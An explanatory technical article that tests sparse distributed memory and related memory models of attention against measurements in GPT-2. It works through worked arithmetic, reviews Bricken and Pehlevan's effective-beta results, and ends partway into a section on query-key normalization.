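# Testing memory models of attention in pretrained GPT-2

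## Attention in GPT-2 and what it means to test a memory model of it

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models, uses attention to carry information from earlier parts of a text to later ones. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Attention is carried out by many small units, called attention heads, that work side by side. For each token, a head compares that token with the ones before it, gives each earlier token a weight, and adds up information from them in proportion to the weights.

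This resembles looking something up in a memory, and several researchers have argued that equations can express the resemblance. Three memory models recur in this work: sparse distributed memory (SDM), which Pentti Kanerva published in 1988 as an account of storage in the brain; the modern Hopfield network, whose update rule has the same form as attention; and contextual maintenance and retrieval (CMR), a psychological model of how people recall lists of words. Even when the formulas match, a trained network can use its attention differently, so testing the claim requires measurements. Researchers have made many of them on GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019.

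### One head, step by step

GPT-2 represents each token as a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smallest version. At the start, this vector is the sum of two learned vectors, one for the token and one for its position in the text. A stack of layers then updates it. Each layer contains attention heads followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. The order of operations below follows Hugging Face's open-source implementation of GPT-2, which many researchers use.

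Before attention, the layer applies LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. In a footnote to *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, Bricken and Pehlevan (2021) write that GPT-2 skips LayerNorm before its first attention layer, and they offer this as a possible reason for an oddity in their first-layer results. The footnote is probably a mistake, since the Hugging Face code applies LayerNorm in every layer, including the first. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced GPT-2, also places LayerNorm at the input of each sub-block.

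Each head then multiplies the normalized vector by three learned matrices and adds a learned offset to each result. This gives three shorter vectors of 64 numbers each, called the query, key and value. The query is used to search the earlier tokens, the key is compared with other tokens' queries, and the value is what the token contributes when it receives weight. To process one token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with every key (the sum of the products of their matching entries) and divides each dot product by √64 = 8 to get the inputs to the softmax.

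A causal mask now removes all later tokens, since GPT-2 learns to predict the next token and must not see it in advance. In the code, the mask overwrites their softmax inputs with −10,000. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each remaining input and divides by the total, which yields attention weights between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. The head's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. In the notation of Bricken and Pehlevan, with K and V for the matrices whose columns are the visible keys and values, and q for the query:

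output = V softmax(β Kᵀq), with β = 1/√n

Here n is the length of the query and key vectors. The inverse temperature β controls how strongly softmax favours the largest input. Every head of GPT-2 has n = 64, so β is 1/8.

Suppose a text has three tokens, and all but the first two of the 64 entries in each vector are zero, so we can write each vector as two numbers. The third token's query is (8, 4).

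| Token | Key | Value | Dot product with query | Softmax input | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 16 | 2 | 0.24 |
| 2 | (1, 4) | (0, 1) | 24 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 3 | (0, 2) | (1, 1) | 8 | 1 | 0.09 |

The weights are *e*² ≈ 7.39, *e*³ ≈ 20.09 and *e*¹ ≈ 2.72, each divided by their sum of 30.19. The output is 0.24 × (1, 0) + 0.67 × (0, 1) + 0.09 × (1, 1), or about (0.33, 0.76), which is closest to the second token's value. A token can give weight to itself, as the third does here.

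The mask doesn't affect the third token, because nothing follows it, but it does affect the second. If the second token's query is (8, 0), the three softmax inputs are 2, 1 and 0. The mask removes the last input, which leaves weights of 0.73 on the first token and 0.27 on the second. The first token of any text can attend only to itself, with a weight of exactly 1.

Without the division by 8, the softmax inputs for the third token would be 16, 24 and 8, and the second token would get more than 0.999 of the weight. Longer queries or keys have the same effect as a larger β. For example, doubling the query to (16, 8) would double the softmax inputs and raise the top weight from 0.67 to 0.87. So although GPT-2 fixes β, its heads can still differ widely in how sharply they attend, because their queries and keys can differ in length.

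The layer then joins the outputs of all its heads end to end, multiplies the result by another learned matrix and adds the product to the token's vector. The next layer therefore computes its queries, keys and values from vectors that contain the results of earlier attention.

### The sizes of GPT-2

Radford and colleagues trained four models and called only the largest one GPT-2. It has 1.5 billion parameters (the learned numbers in its matrices). All four are now called GPT-2. Tests of memory models mostly use the smallest, GPT-2 small, and sometimes the second largest, GPT-2 large.

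GPT-2 small has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, and GPT-2 large has 36 layers and vectors of 1,280. Radford and colleagues do not list the number of heads, but Hugging Face's *Pretrained models* page gives 12 per layer for small and 20 per layer for large, for totals of 144 and 720. Dividing the vector length by the number of heads per layer gives 64 in both models (768/12 and 1,280/20), so the same divisor of 8 and any prediction worked out for n = 64 apply to both. The original paper lists 762 million parameters for the large model, while Hugging Face lists 774 million.

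All four models read at most 1,024 tokens at once, so in a memory theory a head can store at most 1,024 items.

### Attention in the vocabulary of memory

An associative memory is a store that one searches by content. Given a cue that resembles a stored item, perhaps only roughly, it returns the best match, whereas a computer's ordinary memory requires the item's exact location. Bricken and Pehlevan give the example of recognizing a familiar face in poor light. The faces seen before are the stored patterns, the dim image is the query, and the clean version of the right face is the target pattern, which the memory should return.

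A stored pattern has an address, which is the vector that the memory compares with the query, and content, which is what the memory returns. Bricken and Pehlevan call the content the pointer. In an autoassociative memory, the address and content are the same, as with the faces. In a heteroassociative memory, the content is something else, such as the next item in a sequence. For example, the address for the letter *a* returns *b*, and the address for *b* returns *c*.

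In a memory model of attention, each token that the head can see is a stored pattern, with its key as the address and its value as the content. The head's query is the query to the memory. Since separate matrices produce keys and values, a GPT-2 head is in general heteroassociative.

The attention equation has no counterpart to a memory model's target pattern, and nothing in GPT-2 marks one earlier token as the correct one to retrieve. To test whether a head retrieved the right item, researchers have to define the right item themselves, usually by building a text in which it is known. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Li, Benna and colleagues, 2024) did this with a list of 100 common tokens in random order, followed by the same list again. When a token appears for the second time, the useful item to retrieve is the token that followed it the first time.

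Another mismatch is that classical memory models store their patterns in advance and keep them, while GPT-2 computes new keys and values from the text it is processing. Bricken and Pehlevan acknowledge this, and add that in traditional SDM the addresses and contents are known beforehand, whereas a transformer, from its second layer upwards, has to learn how to produce them. The theories therefore describe how a memory is read, and explain much less about how GPT-2 fills it.

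"Best match" also requires a measure of closeness, and the theories do not all use the same one. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed, and their lengths drop out of it. Hamming distance applies to strings of bits and counts the positions at which two strings differ: 10110 and 10011 differ in the third and fifth places, so their distance is 2. SDM in its original form uses bits and Hamming distance. To compare it with attention, Bricken and Pehlevan convert one measure into the other:

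Hamming distance = (n/2) × (1 − cosine similarity), rounded down

For n = 64, the distance is 0 between vectors that point the same way, 32 between vectors at right angles, and 64 between opposed vectors. Bricken and Pehlevan assume, but do not prove, that a mapping between bit strings and continuous vectors with this property exists, at least approximately.

GPT-2 uses the plain dot product instead of either measure, so vector length affects the score. In the three-token example, the cosine similarities between the query (8, 4) and the three keys are 0.89, 0.65 and 0.45, equivalent to Hamming distances of 3, 11 and 17. The first token is the best match by either measure, but the head gives most of its weight to the second because the second key is about twice as long as the first. LayerNorm does not prevent this, since the learned matrices that set the lengths of queries and keys come after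 it. Treating attention as a search for the nearest address therefore requires assuming that such cases are rare or unimportant in the trained model.

### The steps of a test

A full test of a memory model on a trained network has five steps.

1. Derive a prediction. The researcher works out from the memory model what some measurable number in the network ought to be, and does so before measuring it. "Attention resembles memory" rules nothing out. SDM yields a prediction about how sharply heads attend, modern Hopfield networks one about how many tokens share most of the weight, and CMR one about how attention falls off on either side of a repeated word.

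2. Read a quantity from the model. A checkpoint (the saved parameters of a model at one point in training) contains the matrices that produce queries and keys, but the queries and keys themselves exist only once text goes in. The researcher thus has to choose a text as well as a quantity. Bricken and Pehlevan used eight varied passages of prose; Li and colleagues used the repeated list. The quantity may be the softmax input, which Li and colleagues call the attention score, or the attention weight, and the two behave differently. A softmax input depends on one query and one key, while an attention weight also depends on every other token in view.

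3. Compare the two. Bricken and Pehlevan checked whether the measured values fell near reference values from the theory. Li and colleagues adjusted four parameters of CMR separately for each head until its curve came as close as possible to the measured one, and then recorded the remaining error. Fitting makes agreement easier to reach, so a small error after fitting is weaker evidence than an equally small error against a value fixed in advance.

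4. Rule out other explanations. If a simple curve with no memory in it fits just as well, the good fit of the memory model means little. Li and colleagues fitted a bell-shaped Gaussian curve with the same number of parameters for this purpose.

5. Intervene. The researcher switches off the heads that fit the theory and checks whether the model gets worse at a task that should need them, and whether it gets worse than after the loss of the same number of heads chosen at random. Li and colleagues did this too. They caution that the result concerns the heads as a whole, which may matter for some reason other than their likeness to human memory.

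Li and colleagues took all five steps on GPT-2. Bricken and Pehlevan measured sharpness in GPT-2 but took only the first three steps, without testing a rival model or intervening. A comparison of the two papers should give this difference as much weight as the closeness of the fit.

### Why GPT-2

The first reason is that GPT-2's parameters are public. A test of attention needs the numbers inside the network, which a model offered only as an online service does not supply. In *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019), OpenAI released a much smaller model and held back the full one for fear of malicious use. It released the full model that November. Anyone can now download the small model's parameters from Hugging Face's *gpt2* page under the MIT licence, which permits nearly any use.

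Size is the second. A researcher can run GPT-2 small on an ordinary computer and examine all 144 heads one by one.

Bricken and Pehlevan chose GPT-2 partly for its strong results at the time and partly because Hugging Face's software made the analysis "reasonably straightforward". That software can return the attention weights of every layer, and it accepts a mask that sets chosen heads to zero, which is enough for a simple intervention. However, it returns the weights only after softmax. To get the softmax inputs, a researcher has to compute them from the queries and keys or use a library built for inspecting models, such as TransformerLens, which Li and colleagues used to record both the inputs and the weights. Each published study also makes the next one easier, because researchers can check their results against the heads and numbers it reports.

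A drawback of testing GPT-2 is that it dates from 2019, and findings about it may not hold for its successors. Li and colleagues repeated their curve-fitting on Qwen-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, the newest of which, Llama3-8B, dates from 2024. They also repeated it on Pythia, a family of models in many sizes with public checkpoints from throughout training. Those checkpoints let them follow how the memory-like pattern develops, in an analysis that does not include GPT-2.

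## Sparse distributed memory and the attention weights it predicts

SDM weights each stored pattern by a count of memory locations, which shrinks with distance from the query almost as a softmax weight does. The rate depends on one setting, the Hamming radius d, so each radius corresponds to a value of the softmax coefficient β. Researchers can compare that value with the sharpness of a trained model's attention.

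### Writing and reading

*Sparse Distributed Memory and Related Models* (Kanerva, 1992) introduces SDM as a change to ordinary computer memory, which has one location for every possible address. With 20-bit addresses, that takes about a million locations. SDM's addresses are typically 1,000 bits long, and nobody could build 2¹⁰⁰⁰ locations, so SDM has locations only at a random sample of addresses, for example a million of them. This is why the memory is called "sparse".

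The sample is so thin that an address given to the memory practically never belongs to an actual location, so the memory activates every location within d bits of that address. Kanerva chooses d so that only a small fraction of the locations are active at once. In his diagrams, the active locations lie inside a circle around the address. Bricken and Pehlevan keep the word "circle", although the space has as many dimensions as the address has bits.

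To write a pattern, the memory adds the pattern's content to every location in the circle around the pattern's address. Each location has one counter for each bit of content. A 1 raises that bit's counter by one and a 0 lowers it by one, so new contents add to the old ones instead of replacing them. A location near the addresses of several patterns therefore holds the sum of their contents.

To read, the memory activates every location within d bits of the query and adds up their counters. It outputs a 1 where the total is positive and a 0 elsewhere, a majority vote on each bit. If the query equals the address used for writing, the same locations activate and return every copy of the content, along with some copies of other contents. If the query is a few bits off, they still return most of the copies. Flynn, Kanerva and colleagues (1988), in *Sparse Distributed Memory Prototype*, call this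 sensitivity to similarity the memory's main attribute.

Kanerva gives an example of each kind of associative memory. For the autoassociative kind, he stores nine noisy versions of a 256-bit picture of a circle, each with itself as the address. Querying with a tenth noisy version retrieves a much cleaner circle, and querying again with that result retrieves a nearly perfect one. For the heteroassociative kind, he stores pictures of the Roman numerals I to VI, each with the previous picture as its address. Querying with a noisy picture of III then retrieves IV, which retrieves V, with less noise at each step.

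The connection to attention lies in how many copies of each pattern a read returns. A location contributes a copy only if it was in the pattern's circle at writing and is in the query's circle at reading. The number of copies is thus the number of locations in both circles, which is the circle intersection. Kanerva already noted that these overlaps act as weights on the stored words. Bricken and Pehlevan write the whole read operation in terms of them, with I for a pattern's circle intersection with the query:

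output = majority value of (Σ I × content) / (Σ I)

Both sums run over all stored patterns. The division makes the weights add up to 1, as softmax does.

### Counting the circle intersection

Suppose locations fill the space evenly, so that we can count possible addresses instead of locations. Let h be the Hamming distance between the query and a pattern's address, so that the two n-bit strings differ in h bits and agree on the other n − h.

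Now take any location. Let z be the number of agreed bits on which the location differs from both strings, and let c be the number of disputed bits on which it matches the pattern. On the other h − c disputed bits it matches the query. Its distance from the query is then z + c, and its distance from the pattern is z + h − c. It lies in both circles if neither distance exceeds d. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things out of a, the intersection is

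I(h) = Σ C(n − h, z) × C(h, c), over all z and c with z + c ≤ d and z + h − c ≤ d

Bricken and Pehlevan count agreements instead of differences, but their formula gives the same totals. They checked it against the longer formula in Kanerva's 1988 book and against simulations. The formulas agreed, but the numbers printed in the book are slightly wrong. For 1,000-bit addresses, a million locations and a radius of 451, the book gives 1,000 locations when the query and pattern coincide, but the exact value is about 1,072. They suspect rounding caused the discrepancy.

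With n = 16 and d = 4, the sums are small enough to do by hand (all the numbers in this example are my own arithmetic). At a distance of 4, the query and pattern agree on 12 bits and disagree on 4.

| Disputed bits matching the pattern (c) | Ways to choose them | Largest allowed z | Ways to choose the z bits | Locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 + 12 = 13 | 52 |
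| 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 + 12 + 66 = 79 | 474 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 13 | 52 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The total is 580. Most of the shared locations are midway between the pattern and the query, matching each on half of the bits where the two differ.

The table below repeats the count for other distances. Its cosine column converts the Hamming distance h to 1 − h/8, the formula for n = 16.

| Distance h | Cosine | Circle intersection | Natural logarithm | Fall from the row above |
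|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,517 | 7.83 | |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1,152 | 7.05 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 580 | 6.36 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 250 | 5.52 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0 | 70 | 4.25 | 1.27 |
| more than 8 | below 0 | 0 | | |

The logarithm of a decaying exponential falls in a straight line. Here the logarithm of the intersection falls by roughly equal amounts over the first three steps, then faster. The intersection is zero past a distance of 8, because no location can be within 4 bits of two addresses that are more than 8 bits apart. In general, it is zero beyond a distance of 2d.

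The table leaves out odd distances because each gives the same count as the even distance after it. The count is 1,152 at distances 1 and 2, 580 at distances 3 and 4, and so on. As the distance increases one bit at a time, SDM's weights fall in steps, while a softmax weight falls smoothly.

β is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithm as a function of the cosine. Fitting the first three rows gives 2.9, and fitting all five gives 3.5, so even in this small case β depends on how many distances the fit includes.

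Suppose the memory holds three patterns, at distances 2, 4 and 6 from the query. SDM gives them weights of 1,152, 580 and 250, which normalize to 0.58, 0.29 and 0.13. Softmax on the cosines gives 0.58, 0.28 and 0.13 with β = 2.9, and 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11 with β = 3.5. The nearest pattern has more than half of the SDM weight, so it determines the majority vote on every bit, and one read returns it exactly. A fourth pattern at distance 10 would not change the SDM weights, but softmax with β = 2.9 would give it a weight of 0.03.

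### From circle intersection to softmax

Bricken and Pehlevan's argument that attention approximates SDM follows the same steps in general form.

Bricken and Pehlevan first assume that all queries and keys have unit length, so the dot product of a query and a key equals their cosine similarity. This is a substantial assumption for GPT-2, because LayerNorm does not fix the lengths of its queries and keys, though they call it a small step given that transformers already apply LayerNorm. Query-key normalization, a later variant of attention, fixes these lengths.

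Next they approximate the circle intersection by an exponential, c₁ exp(−c₂h), where c₁ and c₂ do not depend on the distance h. Substituting h = (n/2)(1 − cosine) gives a constant times exp(β × cosine), with β = c₂n/2. The constant appears in every pattern's weight, so it cancels in the division. The result is softmax applied to β times the cosine similarities, which is the attention formula for vectors of unit length. In the 16-bit example, the logarithm of the intersection falls by about 0.37 per bit over the first four bits, so β is about 0.37 × 16/2, which is again about 2.9.

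The last step is to fit β. Bricken and Pehlevan compute the exact intersection at each distance and regress its logarithm linearly on the cosine. They fit only distances smaller than d, because the nearest patterns get the most weight, and extend the line to the rest. With n = 64 and d = 15, the exponential follows the intersection closely up to a distance of about 20, and beyond that the intersection falls faster.

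Attention still differs from SDM in two ways. First, it outputs the weighted average itself, without a majority vote. Bricken and Pehlevan relate the vote to the linear projection and LayerNorm that follow attention in a transformer, but do not show that these do the same job. Second, the match requires a location at every one of the 2⁶⁴ addresses (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹), because softmax weights can take any value between 0 and 1, whereas SDM's weights come from whole numbers of locations. The memory is then no longer sparse, and Bricken and Pehlevan acknowledge that this is biologically implausible. They say the human cerebellum, the brain region they compare with SDM, has somewhat under 10¹¹ neurons that could serve as locations. With 10¹¹ locations and a radius of 5, the average circle would contain 0.05 locations (own arithmetic), so most patterns would not be stored.

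They also work out a version of SDM for continuous vectors, in which locations lie on a sphere and the circles become caps on its surface. The overlap of two caps is again roughly exponential in the cosine, but because of the sphere's curvature it does not drop to zero at 2d. Finding no cut-off in a trained model would therefore count against Kanerva's binary memory but not against the continuous version.

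### Three reference radii

Each radius has a matching β, but SDM predicts nothing specific about GPT-2 until we know which radius a transformer should use. Bricken and Pehlevan therefore calculate the best radius for each of three purposes, with 64-bit addresses and a location at every address. All three calculations assume that the stored patterns are random, so patterns other than the target lie about 32 bits from the query, the equivalent of a right angle.

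The first purpose is reliable retrieval when the query equals the target's address exactly. The signal is the expected intersection with the target, and the noise is the standard deviation of the intersections with all the patterns. Let p be the fraction of all addresses inside one circle, r the number of locations and m the number of patterns. The target shares pr locations with the query, and a random pattern shares p²r on average. The ratio of signal to noise is greatest when

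p = 1 / ∛(2mr)

GPT-2's context holds up to 1,024 tokens, so m is at most 2¹⁰. With r = 2⁶⁴, the product 2mr is 2⁷⁵ and p is 2⁻²⁵, or about 3 in 100 million. A circle of radius 10 covers about a third of p as a fraction of the space, and a circle of radius 11 covers somewhat more than p (own arithmetic), which gives a radius of 11.

For the second purpose, capacity, Bricken and Pehlevan look for the radius that lets the memory store the most patterns while still returning all 64 bits correctly with a probability of 99%, again for a query without errors. That radius is 5. The calculation produces the number of patterns instead of taking it as an input, and for a radius of 5 the formula gives about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ (own arithmetic). A head in GPT-2 never has more than 1,024 patterns to store, so it has no obvious reason to use the radius that is best for storing so many.

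The third purpose is to tolerate errors in the query. A read corrects some of the query's bits and may spoil others. Repeated reads bring the query closer to its target if it starts within a certain number of bits, called the critical distance, and take it further away if it starts beyond that. In a memory with 1,000-bit addresses, a million locations, 10,000 patterns and a radius of 451, the critical distance is 188 bits. Bricken and Pehlevan calculate it by converting the signal-to-noise ratio into the probability that a read gets a single bit right, working out the expected distance after the read, and finding where that distance stops being smaller than the starting distance. With 64 bits and 1,024 patterns, the critical distance is longest at a radius of 15.

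Bricken and Pehlevan expect attention to be closest to the third case. Queries in a transformer are unlikely to match a key exactly, partly because the model has to handle text it has never seen. Training also often includes dropout, which adds noise by switching off random parts of the network. They also expect attention to need some capacity, and so to settle between the three radii.

The radii of 11 and 15 depend on the number of patterns. With 512 patterns or fewer, the best radius for critical distance is between 16 and 22, which corresponds to a lower β. Text shorter than 1,024 tokens provides fewer patterns. Bricken and Pehlevan think that learned keys also reduce the effective number, because they are far from randomly spread and many may be too distant from the query to compete. The lower end of the predicted range for β is therefore only approximate.

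Matching the radii that SDM predicts is weaker evidence when the three optimal values are far apart. In Kanerva's usual setting, with 1,000-bit addresses, a million locations and 10,000 patterns, the best radii for signal-to-noise, capacity and critical distance are 447, 444 and 448, so it hardly matters which one a researcher picks. At 64 bits they are 11, 5 and 15, and a trained model's radius could fall in that range for reasons unrelated to SDM. Bricken and Pehlevan call the three values only a weak reference, because keys in a trained model are not random.

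The paper also appears to misprint the fraction of the space inside a circle of radius 15 as 1.22 × 10⁻⁸. The true fraction is 1.22 × 10⁻⁵ (own arithmetic). The accompanying text says that the best fractions for signal-to-noise and critical distance have the same order of magnitude, but this holds only for the misprinted value. The error does not affect the radius of 15 itself.

### The β for each radius

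Turning a radius into a β requires a choice of fit, and at 64 bits the choice makes a large difference.

One option is to take the slope right next to the target, where the weights are largest. When the query equals the pattern's address, the two circles coincide, and their intersection is the number of addresses within d bits, Σ C(64, k) for k from 0 to d. Changing one bit of the query removes C(63, d) locations, namely those that were exactly d bits from the pattern and matched it on the changed bit. Changing a second bit leaves the count as it was, because of the steps described above. Two bits are a change of 1/16 in cosine, so the slope over those two bits is

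β = −16 ln[1 − C(63, d) / Σ C(64, k)]

A second option is Bricken and Pehlevan's method, a least-squares fit to all whole-number distances below d. They also derive a formula for the slope, β = (n − 2d)²/4n, by keeping only the largest term of the sum for the intersection, replacing its binomial coefficients with normal curves and simplifying the result for small distances.

The table compares the three methods. All the values except 35.5 are own arithmetic.

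| Radius d | Best for | Slope over the first two bits | Least-squares fit below d | Normal approximation | Value printed by Bricken and Pehlevan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Capacity | 30.0 | 28.4 | 11.4 | 35.5 |
| 11 | Signal-to-noise | 17.4 | 14.4 | 6.9 | |
| 15 | Critical distance | 12.5 | 9.4 | 4.5 | |

Bricken and Pehlevan give a number only for radius 5 and show the other two radii as lines on a graph. Their number, 35.5, is higher than the result of any of the three methods. It is 1.25 times the result of their stated procedure, and nothing in that procedure explains the difference.

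The normal approximation gives by far the lowest values. Random addresses lie 32 bits apart on average, with a standard deviation of 4 bits, so a radius of 5 is 6.75 standard deviations below the average. That far from the average, the normal curve falls less steeply than the exact count. The derivation also treats as constant a factor that shrinks with distance, which reduces the slope further. Bricken and Pehlevan describe the derivation as only moderately successful and do not use it for their reference values. In the 16-bit example, it gives a β of 1.0, about a third of the fitted value.

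The other two methods are both defensible, but the slope over the first two bits gives a β about a fifth higher than the least-squares fit at radius 11 and about a third higher at radius 15. The slope is exact but describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the target. The least-squares fit covers more distances, including those where a noisy query is likely to be, but its result depends on the distance at which the fit stops.

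Suppose a trained model has a β of 12. The slope over the first two bits puts it close to the best radius for critical distance, the least-squares fit puts it about halfway between the best radii for critical distance and signal-to-noise, and the normal approximation puts it slightly beyond the best radius for capacity. A claim that a trained model's β agrees with SDM therefore has to include the fitting method.

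These values can't be compared directly with GPT-2's fixed β of 1/8, because they apply to unit vectors and GPT-2's queries and keys are much longer. Comparing them requires a measure that accounts for vector length.

### Retrieval simulations

Bricken and Pehlevan compared eight algorithms in simulations to test whether softmax with a fitted β retrieves patterns as well as SDM does. Three were versions of binary SDM. One used the exact circle intersection, another rounded it to whole locations, and the third simulated every location separately. A fourth algorithm kept the binary vectors but used softmax weights. The other four used continuous vectors and took their weights from the binary intersection, the overlap of caps on a sphere, or softmax fitted to either of these.

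The main experiment used 1,024 random patterns with n = 64. Each algorithm started from a stored pattern with up to 12 bits of noise added and had up to 100 reads to recover it. Beyond 12 bits, the noisy query was often closer to another pattern. Bricken and Pehlevan tested six radii from 5 to 27, with 15,360 attempts at each noise level.

The algorithms agreed closely. At a radius of 27, none of them recovered the target, as expected from a critical distance of zero. At a radius of 5, the versions that used the binary intersection failed once the noise reached about 11 bits. Two circles of radius 5 have no locations in common when they are more than 10 bits apart, so the query could no longer reach its target. The softmax versions and the spherical version have no such cut-off and did not fail there. With a radius of 19 and 12 bits of noise, retrieval got worse where the theory predicted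 success. This drop had no explanation, but it was statistically significant only for softmax weights on binary vectors.

Bricken and Pehlevan conclude from this experiment that the approximation is tight, but they measured how close the final query was to the target, and algorithms with quite different weights can produce the same final query. For example, with a radius of 15, 1,024 random patterns and a query 12 bits from its target, SDM gives the target about 68% of the total weight on average, while softmax with the least-squares β of 9.4 gives it about 15% (own arithmetic). Bricken and Pehlevan argue that distant patterns do not matter because each has a weight close to zero, but nearly all the patterns in a random set are distant, and their small weights add up. Retrieval still succeeds because the contents of random patterns mostly cancel out. That cancellation does not affect the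 attention weights a researcher reads from a model, so the simulations support the equivalence of the two memories' outputs better than the equivalence of their weights.

Simulating every location separately took a lot of computation, so Bricken and Pehlevan used only 100,000 locations for that version. Of the six radii, only 19 then worked, because a circle of radius 19 contains about 78 of the 100,000 locations, while a circle of radius 15 contains only about one (own arithmetic). All three reference radii are too small for a memory of this size, and are the best choices only for a memory with a location at every address.

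The results with 1,000-bit addresses were similar, except at a radius of 447. There, the continuous versions that used actual intersections kept retrieving the target at noise levels where all the softmax versions got worse. The softmax versions began to decline at around 300 bits of noise, near the theoretical critical distance, while the versions that used intersections did better than the theory predicted. Bricken and Pehlevan say they cannot fully explain this, but note that the exponential fit is less accurate at large distances.

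Images were a harder test because they are not random. Bricken and Pehlevan used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles. They tested only the four continuous algorithms, because reducing the MNIST digits to bits changed the distances between them. They stored 1,024 digits as raw pixels, with 784 numbers per digit. Retrieval mostly failed, working only with the smallest of the six radii and at low noise levels. Many digits look alike, so a large circle picks up too many near-copies of the target. The algorithms still agreed with one another, so the problem was the assumption of random patterns, not the step from SDM to softmax.

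Bricken and Pehlevan then trained a matrix to compress each image to 64 numbers before comparison, much as a head's learned matrices produce queries and keys. They trained it to restore a noisy image to its original in one read. During training, the memory held the full training sets of 60,000 digits or 50,000 photographs and used softmax weights with β fitted to SDM. Retrieval improved greatly at radii of 5, 9 and 11 but not at 15, 19 and 27, which they suspect are too large for so many patterns. This conflicts with their expectation that attention should be nearest to a radius of 15, although that expectation was for 1,024 patterns.

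The algorithms also agreed on the compressed images, except for the binary intersection at a radius of 5, which again failed at high noise. Limiting the number of locations made retrieval gradually worse. The trained matrix performed noticeably worse on images it had not seen in training, and results were worse on CIFAR10 than on the other collection. The photographs retrieved from CIFAR10 were often wrong even when their cosine similarity to the target was high, probably because the photographs in it resemble each other so much.

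## Measuring how sharply GPT-2 attends: the effective β test

Bricken and Pehlevan combine GPT-2's fixed β and the lengths of its queries and keys into one number per head, the effective β, to compare GPT-2 with SDM's reference values.

### From softmax inputs to an effective β

Since a dot product is the product of two lengths and a cosine, a softmax input in GPT-2 has two factors:

softmax input = (length of query × length of key / 8) × cosine

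With unit vectors, the softmax input would be β × cosine, so the part in brackets corresponds to β. When the query and key point the same way, the cosine is 1 and the softmax input equals β. Bricken and Pehlevan estimate a head's β as the largest softmax input they can find in it.

They ran eight texts through GPT-2 small and GPT-2 large. One text had 195 tokens and the others had more than 700. For each head, they computed the dot products of the queries and keys, divided them by 8, and kept the largest result. They ignored large negative results because their exponentials are near zero and hardly affect the attention weights.

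In the three-token example, the query (8, 4) and the keys (2, 0), (1, 4) and (0, 2) give softmax inputs of 2, 3 and 1, so the effective β is 3. The part in brackets is 4.6 for the second key and 2.2 for the other two (own arithmetic). This head has no single β because its keys differ in length, and the effective β is too low for the second key and too high for the other two.

### What the two models produced

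The effective βs ranged from 3 to 71, and almost all were between 3 and 12.

Bricken and Pehlevan also plotted the softmax inputs from every layer, head and text together. In both models, the distribution is roughly normal and centred close to zero, with more than half the inputs negative. The distribution for GPT-2 small leans to the left, which they can't explain. They liken the overall shape to that of the distances between random addresses, most of which are nearly at right angles to each other.

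Most of the softmax inputs are below zero, which means that the query and key are more than a right angle apart. Bricken and Pehlevan cite this as a reason to think that a head effectively stores far fewer than 1,024 patterns. But half of all random keys would also be that far from the query, and their calculation for 1,024 random patterns already accounts for this. The majority would have to be large to change the effective number of patterns much, and they do not give its size.

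Bricken and Pehlevan took the largest softmax input in each head for a given text and averaged these maxima over the heads in each layer to see how sharpness changes with depth. In both models and for all eight texts, the average starts high in the first layer, dips, spikes in the middle layers and then falls. A larger β corresponds to a smaller radius, so on this reading the middle layers retrieve from very few patterns and the last layers from more. Bricken and Pehlevan find it somewhat reassuring that other researchers had measured a similar profile in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, although BERT's first layer differs.

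Because the profile averages maxima, one unusual head could produce a spike. If 11 of the 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2 small had an effective β of 8 and the last had 71, the average would be 13 (own arithmetic). The profile also doesn't test SDM, because SDM doesn't predict which layers should use a small radius.

### The footnote about LayerNorm

GPT-2's first layer appears to retrieve from few patterns, while BERT's first layer retrieves from more patterns than any of its other layers do. Bricken and Pehlevan try to explain this oddity in a footnote by claiming, mistakenly, that GPT-2, unlike BERT, skips LayerNorm before its first attention layer.

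OpenAI's original code confirms the mistake. A single function defines every layer, and it normalizes the token's vector before attention. In the first layer, that vector is the sum of the token and position vectors. The PyTorch code in *GPT-2 PyTorch block module* (thomwolf, 2019) has the same order of operations.

The high values in GPT-2's first layer therefore can't come from a missing LayerNorm in the model, but they could come from leaving LayerNorm out of the measurement. Hugging Face's software returns attention weights only after softmax, so Bricken and Pehlevan had to get the queries and keys another way. If they recomputed them without the first layer's LayerNorm, their first-layer values describe a calculation that GPT-2 never performs. If they read the queries and keys from the running model, the values are correct and only the explanation is wrong. Which method they used isn't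 clear from their description of the procedure, but their code is public, and a replication could check.

LayerNorm also matters to their wider argument because they treat it as a rough substitute for scaling vectors to unit length. *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that fine-tuning, a short period of further training, can remove all LayerNorms from every size of GPT-2 with little loss. Cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error, rises by only 0.03 for the largest model. A trained GPT-2 can therefore do without LayerNorm, which makes it harder to argue that attention works well because LayerNorm supplies the normalization SDM needs. The fine-tuning may have changed the query and key matrices to compensate, and measuring vector lengths before and after would show whether it did.

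### Learned β in translation models

Query-key normalization allows a more direct measurement. Henry, Dachapally and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* because dot products have no upper limit, and a large one can take nearly all the weight. Softmax depends only on the differences between its inputs, so inputs of 760, 752 and 750 give the same weights as 12, 4 and 2. In both cases the first token gets more than 99.9% of the weight, even though 760 is only about 1% larger than 752.

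Henry and colleagues scale every query and key to length 1, which limits the dot products to between −1 and 1. That range is too narrow for softmax to ignore irrelevant tokens, so they multiply the cosines by a number g that the model learns in training:

output = V softmax(g × cosines)

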